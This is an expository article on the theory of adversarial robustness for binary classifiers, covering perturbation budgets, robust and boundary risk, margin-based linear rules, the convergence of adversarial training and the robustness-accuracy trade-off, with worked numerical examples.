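# Optimal decision rules and margins for binary classifiers under adversarial perturbation budgets

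## Classifiers, margins and perturbation budgets

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes. A spam filter, for example, takes a message encoded as a list of numbers and returns either "spam" or "legitimate". Such a rule can be right about almost every ordinary message and still fail on messages that a sender has altered to fool it. Researchers met this problem early in spam filtering, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). The problem drew wide attention after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for the eye to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

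The theory assumes an idealised attacker who can move each input by at most a fixed distance, called the perturbation budget. The aim is to determine which decision rule makes the fewest errors against this attacker, how far its boundary must lie from the data, and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered inputs. In practice this loss has been large. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites 71% accuracy under attack for a leading robust method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, compared with more than 99% for a leading ordinary classifier when there is no attack.

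An input x is a vector of d real numbers, and its label y is either +1 or −1. Most classifiers compute a score f(x) and output its sign. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the score is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Its boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. A score of exactly zero counts as an error here, whatever the true label.

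### The adversary and the budget

The adversary acts at test time, when the classifier is already fixed. Security researchers call this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts the training data. The adversary knows the classifier, sees an input x and replaces it with x + δ, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε, the budget.

The size of a perturbation δ is measured by a norm, and the choice of norm matters as much as the number ε. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In two dimensions, an ℓ2 budget lets the adversary reach every point of a disc of radius ε around x, while an ℓ∞ budget gives a square with sides of length 2ε. The CIFAR-10 figure above assumes an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so all the colour values in an image can shift simultaneously, each by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. At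 equal ε, the ℓ∞ adversary is stronger, and increasingly so as the dimension d grows, because moving all d coordinates by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d.

The definitions depend only on whether a harmful perturbation exists, not on whether an attacker with limited computing power could find it, a distinction Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

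### Standard, robust and boundary risk

Suppose that inputs and labels come from some fixed probability distribution. The standard risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on an input as it stands; standard accuracy is one minus that. The robust risk is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the output differ from the true label:

standard risk = P( y f(x) ≤ 0 )

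robust risk = P( y f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The adversary may also choose δ = 0 and leave the input alone, so every ordinary error is a robust error too. The robust errors that remain fall on inputs that the classifier gets right until someone moves them. Their probability is the boundary risk. No input can belong to both groups, so the probabilities add:

robust risk = standard risk + boundary risk

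If a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and right on another 12% that lie within distance ε of the decision boundary, its robust risk is 17%. At ε = 0 the second group is empty, so the robust risk equals the ordinary risk of 5%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method on this identity. They defined the boundary term by nearness to the set where f(x) = 0. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that this definition fails for some discontinuous scores and tacitly assumes a boundary with no thickness. A definition based directly on the correctly classified inputs that some perturbation can flip, such as the one Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues use in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), avoids both problems.

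The definitions so far compare the output at the moved point with the label of the original point. Authors disagree about whether this is the right comparison, since a perturbation might change the correct answer. Gourdeau and colleagues call the fixed-label version "constant in the ball" and prefer "exact in the ball", which compares the output at x + δ with the true label at x + δ, because under the fixed-label version even a perfect classifier can have positive robust risk. Their extreme case is parity, where the label depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping one bit always changes the correct answer, so the true rule itself has a fixed-label robust risk of 1. The fixed-label version is easier to evaluate, however, because it needs only the label of x, whereas the alternative requires labels for points that never appeared in the data. The two agree when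 perturbations are too small to change the true label, as with faint changes to a photograph. Suggala and colleagues propose a stricter redefinition, and other work studies consistent attacks, which preserve the true label. Below, robust risk has the fixed-label meaning unless stated otherwise.

### Distance to a linear boundary

The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the decision boundary, measured in the adversary's norm. A classifier's margin on a dataset is the smallest of these distances. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures robustness by the mean distance over all inputs, which can be large even when a few inputs lie very close to the boundary.

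For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. A perturbation δ changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ, so all that matters is how large w·δ can get. The dual norm answers that. For a given norm, the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of size at most 1:

‖w‖∗ = max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, because an ℓ∞ adversary does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance in the direction that hurts. With budget ε, then, w·δ takes every value between −ε‖w‖∗ and +ε‖w‖∗. The adversary wants to push the score against the true label, and the worst achievable value of y times the score is

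y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗

The point is safe exactly when this is positive, that is, when y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖∗. The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is the distance to the boundary:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the distance formula for the whole ℓ_p family.

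For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the point x = (1, 1) with label +1 has a score of 7. The ℓ2 norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 7/5 = 1.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.16, −0.12). The ℓ1 norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 7/7 = 1, and an adversary can reach the boundary at the origin by lowering both coordinates by 1. With a budget of 1.2, an ℓ∞ adversary can therefore get this point misclassified, but an ℓ2 adversary cannot.

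Random noise is much less likely to change a classifier's output than an adversarially chosen perturbation of the same length. For linear rules in d dimensions, Franceschi and colleagues show that noise must typically be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d before it changes the output with a given small probability. This factor is of order 100 in 10,000 dimensions, which explains how a classifier can tolerate random noise and still misclassify an input after an imperceptible change.

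The formula also shows that low standard risk does not guarantee large margins. Fawzi and colleagues describe square images that contain either one vertical line (class +1) or one horizontal line (class −1). The background adds a small amount a to every pixel in the first class and subtracts a from every pixel in the second. Suppose the images are five pixels by five and a = 0.02. A linear rule that sums the pixels, divides by 5 and subtracts 1 gives every vertical image a score of 0.1 and every horizontal image a score of −0.1, so its standard risk is zero. Each weight is 1/5, so ‖w‖2 = 1 and ‖w‖1 = 5. Every image therefore lies 0.1 from the boundary in ℓ2 but only 0.02 in ℓ∞. The robust risk is zero for ℓ∞ budgets below 0.02 and rises to 1 at 0.02, all of it boundary risk.

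No linear rule with zero standard risk has a larger average ℓ2 distance on these images. A quadratic rule can do better because it can respond to the direction of the line. An adversary then has to alter the line visibly. The best robust classifier therefore depends on the hypothesis class, the set of rules from which a method may choose.

### The best rule with and without an adversary

Now suppose that any decision rule is allowed. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is +1 given the input x. Without an adversary, a rule that outputs +1 at x errs there with probability 1 − η(x), and one that outputs −1 errs with probability η(x). The standard risk is the average of these error probabilities over all inputs. Because the error probability at x depends only on the output at x, picking the more probable label at each point minimises the risk. The resulting rule is the Bayes classifier,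 which outputs +1 where η(x) > 1/2, −1 where η(x) < 1/2, and either label where η(x) = 1/2.

An optimal robust classifier, often called the adversarial Bayes classifier, is a rule with the lowest robust risk at a given budget. The point-by-point method does not find it because the robust risk at x depends on the labels the rule assigns to all points within ε of x, as Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) explain in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. If the rule outputs +1 throughout that neighbourhood, the risk at x is 1 − η(x), as before. If it outputs −1 throughout, the risk is η(x). If it outputs both labels in the neighbourhood, the adversary can always move x to a point with the wrong label, so the risk is 1 whatever the true label. The label assigned at x therefore also affects the risk at every point within ε of x.

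A one-dimensional example from Frank's paper shows that the Bayes classifier can be suboptimal under adversarial perturbation. Negative examples fill the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 with density 1/5, for a total probability of 0.1. Positive examples fill the rest of the interval from −1 to 1 with density 3/5, for a total probability of 0.9. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes classifier outputs −1 on the middle interval and +1 elsewhere, and makes no errors without perturbation. If the adversary has a budget of 1/8, it can push examples within 1/8 of either boundary point across that boundary, where they are misclassified. These examples include positives with probability 0.15 and negatives with probability 0.05, so the Bayes classifier has a robust risk of 0.20. A rule that always outputs +1 misclassifies every negative example but no positive ones, so its robust risk is 0.10. Frank shows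 that no rule does better.

Only negative examples occur at the point 0.2, so η(0.2) = 0 and the pointwise method assigns the label −1 there. If a rule that outputs +1 everywhere is changed to output −1 at that point alone, every positive example between 0.25 and 0.325 can be perturbed to 0.2 and misclassified, and the robust risk rises from 0.10 to 0.145. No negative example becomes safe, since each can still reach points labelled +1. The standard risk doesn't change, because a single point has probability zero. More generally, two rules that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same standard risk but can have different robust risks.

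In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) give a similar example with three classes, whose bell-shaped distributions are centred at −μ, 0 and μ. The middle class is the most probable at 0, but a classifier that never predicts it can have lower robust risk than the Bayes classifier.

In Frank's example, the rule with zero standard risk has twice the lowest achievable robust risk. The constant rule achieves the lowest robust risk but misclassifies a tenth of unperturbed inputs. No classifier minimizes both risks, so there is a robustness-accuracy trade-off even though the distribution is fully known and every rule is permitted.

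In practice, a learner has only a sample of labelled examples, and minimising the number of errors on that sample is generally computationally intractable, even without an adversary. Methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function of y f(x) such as the logistic loss, which falls as the score moves further to the correct side. Adversarial training applies this loss to the worst perturbation of each training example within a budget that the designer fixes beforehand. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that a budget of zero gives ordinary training, while a large enough budget puts every input within reach of every training point, so the best remaining rule outputs the more frequent label everywhere.

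## Maximum-margin linear rules and robust optimisation, 2009 to 2024

A support vector machine is a method for choosing a linear rule with a large margin. When some hyperplane has every training example on its correct side, the method picks the hyperplane farthest from the nearest example. It does so by solving

minimise ‖w‖2 subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

The constraints set the scale of w, so at the solution the nearest example has a score of exactly 1 or −1 and lies at distance 1/‖w‖2 from the boundary. Minimising ‖w‖2 therefore maximises the margin. When no hyperplane separates the classes, the constraints cannot all hold, and the method instead minimises a penalty on the size of w plus the sum of the hinge losses [1 − y(w·x + b)]+, where [z]+ = max(z, 0). An example's loss is zero when y(w·x + b) is at least 1 and increases linearly as that value falls below 1.

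### The worst-case hinge loss

Suppose an adversary can move each example by up to ε. The hinge loss never falls as y(w·x + b) falls, so the most damaging perturbation is the one that lowers this quantity most, and the dual-norm formula puts that reduction at ε‖w‖∗. The worst-case loss is therefore

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [1 − y(w·(x + δ) + b)]+ = [1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗]+

The right-hand side no longer contains a search over perturbations and is convex in w and b, so standard solvers can minimise it. The same substitution works for any loss that decreases with the score, as Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove for ℓ2 budgets in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already derived the logistic version for ℓ∞ budgets, ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖1)), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

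The term ε‖w‖∗ resembles the penalties that statisticians add to a loss to keep weights small, but it is inside the loss. Once an example's score is large enough, its loss is close to zero with or without the term, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights however well the rule fits. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) gives a geometric description for linear models, in which adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss and a weight penalty rescales the loss.

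Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained networks against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. But an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, was too strong and left the training error above 5%. An unprotected logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the digits when they were perturbed at the same budget.

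### One budget shared by all examples

An exact match with the ordinary penalty does exist, but for a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, gave the adversary a single total budget c to divide among all the training examples, so that the sizes of the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear rule separates the data, minimising the worst-case sum of hinge losses is the same problem as

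minimise c‖w‖∗ + Σ [1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)]+

When the data are not separable, minimising the worst-case hinge loss under a total perturbation budget c is equivalent to training a regularised support vector machine. Moving an example by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖∗, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖∗ in total. It can always reach this bound because every linear rule misclassifies at least one example. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so moving it a distance c in the worst direction adds exactly c‖w‖∗.

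A small case shows how the two adversaries differ. Suppose three examples have y(w·x + b) equal to 3, 0.5 and −1, and ‖w‖∗ = 1. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 2, for a total of 2.5. An adversary with a budget of 1 for each example raises the total to 4.5, with losses of 0, 1.5 and 3. Perturbing the first example doesn't increase its loss. An adversary with a shared budget of 3 uses it all on the third example and raises the total to 2.5 + 3‖w‖∗ = 5.5.

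Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative, since m examples with a budget of c each can move by a total of mc. The objection is fair for measurement noise, which is unlikely to move every example in the worst direction, but it is weaker for evasion, where an attacker can perturb every input by the full ε. Robust risk is defined with separate budgets, so the equivalence does not make an ordinary support vector machine robust to a per-input budget of c.

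The theorem also fails on separable data, where the penalised sum is only an upper bound. If every example scores far above 1, a small shared budget cannot raise any hinge loss, yet the penalty c‖w‖∗ remains. This matters for support vector machines that apply a linear rule to transformed inputs, because some common transformations make every dataset separable. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives a version without this restriction. The adversary may alter the whole data distribution as long as the average distance moved is at most c, and the loss is the average of −y w·x over the worst-scoring fraction q of the data. The worst case adds exactly c‖w‖∗/q for any dataset, because this loss has no flat part where a perturbation would have no effect.

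Xu and colleagues used their equivalence to explain why support vector machines perform well on new data. They paired each test example, where possible, with a nearby training example that had the same label. As the sample grows, the share of test examples left unpaired tends to zero, so nearly all of the test set is a slightly perturbed copy of the training set. A rule that is robust to small perturbations therefore performs nearly as well on the test set as on the training set.

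### The largest budget a linear rule can withstand

If an adversary can perturb each example by up to ε, a linear rule makes no robust training errors exactly when it separates the data with a margin greater than ε. Such a rule exists if and only if ε < γ, where γ is the maximum margin any linear rule attains on the dataset, measured in the adversary's norm.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that training with the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), with b = 0, behaves differently on the two sides of this threshold. When the budget is below γ, the worst-case loss can approach zero, but only as the weights grow without limit. When the budget is above γ, the single finite solution equals that of ordinary training with an added dual-norm penalty of a suitable strength. The link between robustness and regularisation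 therefore reappears for separate budgets once the budget is too large for any linear rule to satisfy.

Below the threshold, an equal ℓ2 budget does not change which rule is best. It reduces the room around every example by the same ε, so a rule with margin 2 keeps 2 − ε, a rule with margin 1.5 keeps 1.5 − ε, and the first stays ahead. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, give the exact solution. If w_M denotes the weights of the support vector machine without an adversary, the robust weights are

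w = w_M / (1 − ε‖w_M‖2)

and they exist only for ε < 1/‖w_M‖2, which is the maximum margin. The weights get longer as ε grows, but their direction, and hence the decision boundary, stays the same.

How large γ can be depends on the data. Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that the distance between the class means limits the robustness of every linear rule, however one trains it. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the means of two equally common classes, let all inputs lie within M of the origin, and take b = 0. Then

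mean ℓ2 distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖2 + 2M × standard risk

For a correctly classified input, the distance to the decision boundary times ‖w‖2 equals y w·x. The average of y w·x over all inputs is ½ w·(μ₊ − μ₋), which is at most ½‖w‖2‖μ₊ − μ₋‖2. On misclassified inputs y w·x is negative, so dividing this average by ‖w‖2 understates the average distance, by at most 2M for each error. If the linear rule includes a constant b, the second term becomes 4M times the standard risk. Unequal class frequencies add a further term.

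The smallest distance cannot exceed the average, so on separable data γ is at most half the distance between the class means. In the earlier example of five-by-five images with vertical and horizontal lines, the means differ by 0.04 in every pixel, so half the distance between them is 0.1. The pixel-summing rule achieves this distance, so no error-free linear rule can beat it.

The bound is less informative for rules that make errors. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s on MNIST images scaled to unit length. The mean distance to its boundary was 0.08, whereas an image's nearest neighbour in the other class was 0.72 away on average. Its training error was 4.8%, so with M = 1 the risk term alone is at least 0.096, which already exceeds the measured mean distance of 0.08. The comparison with more flexible rules is more informative. The mean distance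 was 0.19 for a quadratic support vector machine and 0.24 for a cubic one, and both made far fewer errors.

### Choosing the margin to match the adversary

An equal budget leaves the best direction unchanged only if the method maximises the margin in the adversary's norm. For example, a training set might contain two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The ordinary support vector machine maximises the ℓ2 margin, so its boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the points, and w = (2, 1). Each point has a score of 5 in absolute value. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3, so the ℓ∞ margin is 5/3, or about 1.67.

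The rule w = (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate. Its scores are 2 and −2, and its ℓ1 norm is 1, so its ℓ∞ margin is 2, the largest possible for these points.

| Rule | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | Robust training errors at an ℓ∞ budget of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 | both points |
| w = (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

Each unit of weight on the second coordinate adds only 1 to the separation of each point, but lets an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.8 subtract 1.8, so any weight there hurts the classifier. An ℓ2 adversary has to split its budget between the coordinates, so some weight on the second coordinate helps.

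Budgets can also differ between examples, for instance when some measurements are less reliable than others. For ℓ2 budgets ε_i, the robust max-margin rule of Salehi and Hassibi solves

minimise ‖w‖2 subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 + ε_i‖w‖2 for every example i

Dividing by ‖w‖2 shows that the rule maximises the smallest value of distance minus budget, so examples with larger budgets need to be farther from the boundary. Suppose (2, 0) has label +1, (0, −2) has label −1, and the boundary must pass through the origin. Without an adversary, the best direction for w is (1, 1), and both points lie 1.41 from the boundary. If the first point has a budget of 1 and the second has none, the first has 0.41 left after its budget. The robust rule changes the direction of w to about (0.91, 0.41). The distances become 1.82 and 0.82, and each point has 0.82 left after its budget.

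Such a rule exists whenever the largest budget is below the ordinary maximum margin, but it can also exist when the largest budget is above it. In the example, one still exists when the first budget rises to 1.5, above the margin of 1.41. Salehi and Hassibi ran simulations with 100 Gaussian examples in 40 dimensions and perturbed 40% of the points. The robust and ordinary rules had similar test errors at small budgets, but the robust rule had lower error at large ones.

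### What adversarial training converges to, and how fast

In practice people rarely solve these constrained problems directly and instead run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On separable data with a logistic or exponential loss, the weights never converge, because making them longer always lowers the loss. Their direction does converge, and without an adversary its limit is the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction. This convergence is very slow. After t steps the margin is still below its maximum by an amount of order 1/log t, according to the survey of rates in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026).

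A one-example dataset from Charles and colleagues shows how slowly gradient descent approaches the maximum margin. The example is (1, 0) with label +1, the weights start at (0, 1), and the step size is 1. Updates change only the first weight, which grows roughly like ln t over t steps, while the second stays at 1. The best possible margin is 1, but gradient descent on the logistic loss needs about 1,100 steps to reach 0.99 and about five billion to reach 0.999.

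Adversarial training gets to a margin equal to its budget much sooner. Charles and colleagues first prove this for a variant of the perceptron, an early algorithm that updates its weights only on examples it gets wrong. Their variant updates whenever an example lies within ε of the boundary, and adds yx − εw/‖w‖2 to the weights. If all inputs have length at most 1, each update increases the component of w along the maximum-margin direction by at least γ − ε, while the squared length of w grows by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates, T(γ − ε) can therefore be no more than √T(1 + ε), which gives

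T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm stops after at most 196 updates with a margin of at least 0.4. For logistic regression trained by gradient descent, the worst-case loss falls at a rate of ln(t)²/t, and the number of steps needed to reach margin ε is polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps.

This result depends on the gradient steps. If each round instead uses an arbitrary linear rule that fits the training data and every adversarial example so far, the number of rounds needed to reach a large margin can grow exponentially with the dimension.

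Charles and colleagues tested budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two circles of synthetic points, with a maximum margin of 1, and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, with a maximum margin of about 1.22. On both datasets, training quickly reached a margin equal to the budget and then slowed.

Li and colleagues show that adversarial training can converge to the maximum-margin direction faster than training on clean data. They measure the error as one minus the cosine of the angle to that direction. For an ℓ2 budget, they prove that this error is of order 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for clean data. The result requires a budget just below the maximum margin γ, with a gap that shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, so the designer has to know γ before training starts. In a simulation with four points and a budget of 95% of the margin, adversarial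 training was clearly faster over 25,000 steps. Convergence can also be sped up without an adversary, since gradient descent with normalised steps closes the margin gap at a rate of 1/t on clean data, and accelerated methods are faster still.

For other norms, the adversary also changes the rule that gradient descent converges to. Li and colleagues show that this limit is the rule with the largest ℓ2 margin on the perturbed data, a compromise between the algorithm's norm and the adversary's. For the points ±(2, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget ε below 1, the limit is the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε). With a budget of zero, this is the ordinary rule (2, 1). At a budget of 0.5 it is (3, 1), with an ℓ∞ margin of 1.75, and for budgets of 1 or more it is (1, 0).

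The original proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove that requirement for ℓ∞ budgets and show that any constant step size leads to the same limit. They also improve the bound on the distance to the limiting direction after t steps from order 1/√(ln t) to order ln ln t/ln t, and give a dataset on which no better rate is possible. Convergence at this rate is still slow, since ln ln t/ln t falls only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion. The loss can behave worse than the direction, because for any budget and any number of steps, some separable dataset keeps the worst-case loss above a fixed positive level for that many steps.

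### When the algorithm favours the wrong norm

The compromise with the algorithm's norm can worsen performance on new data. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study steepest descent, a family of algorithms that measure the length of a step in different norms. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent uses the ℓ1 norm and changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. They prove that, with infinitesimally small steps, adversarial training with the ℓr algorithm converges to the rule with the smallest ℓr norm among those that score every perturbed training example at least 1 on the correct side. On the points ±(2, 1), coordinate descent finds the direction (1, 0) at every ℓ∞ budget below 2, while gradient descent reaches it only once the budget is at least 1.

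A small ℓ1 norm helps against an ℓ∞ adversary because the ℓ1 norm of the weights determines how far the adversary can shift the score. How much it helps depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues derive bounds on robust test error for the case where only k of the d true weights and k of the input coordinates are non-zero. The perturbation term in these bounds is proportional to εk for ℓ1 rules and to ε√(kd) for ℓ2 rules. With k = 4 and d = 10,000, these are 4ε and 200ε. When the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the bounds are lower for ℓ2 rules, so matching the adversary's dual norm is not always best.

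Their simulations with dense weights and dense inputs showed a larger effect than the bounds suggested. Without perturbations, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points wider for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. Gradient descent could match coordinate descent when each weight was written as a difference of two squares, although this did not change the set of available rules. The advantage of coordinate descent generally grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum margin. It must vanish when the budget equals the maximum margin, because every algorithm in the family then converges to the same rule.

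## The claim that robustness costs accuracy and the first replies, 2018 to 2020

Many researchers at first expected adversarial training to improve standard accuracy too. A good classifier should ignore tiny changes to its input, so training on the worst perturbed copy of each example looked like the most helpful way to enlarge a dataset. The known drawbacks were longer training and a possible need for more data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested the effect on standard accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Adversarial training did help when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. With the full training sets, it generally lowered standard accuracy, and larger budgets lowered it further. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.20%, and adversarial training gave the following results.

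| ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Training on an even mixture of clean and perturbed images did not remove the tradeoff. At a budget of 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but reduced robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, however, adversarial training did not lower standard accuracy, which was 99.36% with it and 99.31% without. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar tradeoff without any adversarial training. Across 18 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, smaller perturbations were enough to make the more accurate networks misclassify images.

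### A problem in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss might come from the data and not from a flaw in the training method. They constructed a problem with one strong feature and d weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given the label the features are independent:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = normal variables with mean θy and variance 1

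Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and θ = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A rule using only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2θ = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging rule is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so an adversary with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign. The rule based on that feature therefore remains 95% accurate.

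The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, linear or not. If the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2θ, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard risk

To see why, consider the attack that subtracts 2θy from each weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features of an attacked example then have exactly the distribution of those of an unperturbed example from the opposite class. Any output that is correct for an attacked example is therefore an error on an unperturbed example of the opposite class with the same features. The two kinds of example differ only in the distribution of x₁, and no value of x₁ is more than p/(1 − p) times as common in one class as in the other. Since the classes are equally common, accuracy under this attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard risk. A stronger attack can only reduce it.

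With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, one with 96% has at most 76%, and one with 100% has 0%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong-feature rule attains. More data does not raise these limits, because the bound holds even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly.

A classifier that minimises the worst-case hinge loss puts no weight on the weak features, because the adversary can subtract more from the score through each feature than that feature adds on average. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when θ ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, an ordinary support vector machine relies on the weak features and has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

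They looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained to distinguish 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports the mechanism for linear classifiers on one pair of digits, but does not show that photographs have the same structure.

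Zhang and colleagues used a simpler example in 2019 to motivate a training objective called TRADES. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of length ε. The Bayes classifier classifies every input correctly, but every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so the adversary can always cause an error.

| Rule | Standard risk | Boundary risk | Robust risk |
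|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No rule has a robust risk below 1/2. The labels contain no noise, unlike the strong feature in the Tsipras model, so the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from how closely the classes are packed. The trade-off also depends on matching the intervals to the budget. If the intervals stay 0.1 long and the budget falls to 0.01, only inputs within 0.01 of the nine internal boundaries are at risk, and the Bayes classifier's robust risk drops to 0.18, well below that of the constant rule.

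### Changing the definition of an adversarial error

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that the trade-off follows from the fixed-label definition of robust risk. They instead compare the classifier with a reference rule g, such as a human labeller. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if three conditions hold:

- the classifier agrees with g at x
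- g gives x and x + δ the same label
- the classifier gives x + δ a different label

Adversarial risk is then the probability that such a perturbation exists within the budget. It corresponds to boundary risk because it excludes ordinary errors.

When g is the Bayes classifier, the trade-off disappears. The Bayes classifier then has zero adversarial risk, since it cannot change its output where g does not, and it also has the lowest standard risk. Any rule that minimises standard risk plus a multiple λ of adversarial risk must therefore be a Bayes classifier, if ties between the labels have probability zero. In the alternating-interval example, the Bayes classifier's risk from perturbations falls from 1 to 0.

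The result depends on g labelling perturbed inputs correctly. In the Tsipras model with the numbers above, shifting the weak features changes the Bayes label more than 99% of the time, so nearly all of these errors no longer count under the new definition. That is reasonable if the shift changes the input's true class, but not if the weak features are words that a spammer adds to a message, because the message is still spam. Suggala and colleagues assume that the human labeller is a Bayes classifier, and acknowledge that the trade-off returns if the reference rule is not one.

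They also show that the fixed-label definition produces no trade-off if some Bayes classifier almost never changes its output within ε of an input. If no Bayes classifier meets this margin condition, giving adversarial risk enough weight leads to a rule whose standard risk is above the minimum. Their example shows that noisy labels alone do not create a trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the label is +1 with probability 0.7 in the right square and 0.3 in the left. Even the Bayes classifier errs 30% of the time, but its boundary can run midway between the squares, at a distance of 1 from each. In simulations with 100,000 examples, adversarially trained linear rules kept a standard risk of 0.3 for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1. Above that, the risk could rise, depending on λ.

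Suggala and colleagues could not say whether image datasets meet the condition at the usual budgets. An earlier user study suggested that CIFAR-10 does not meet it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget.

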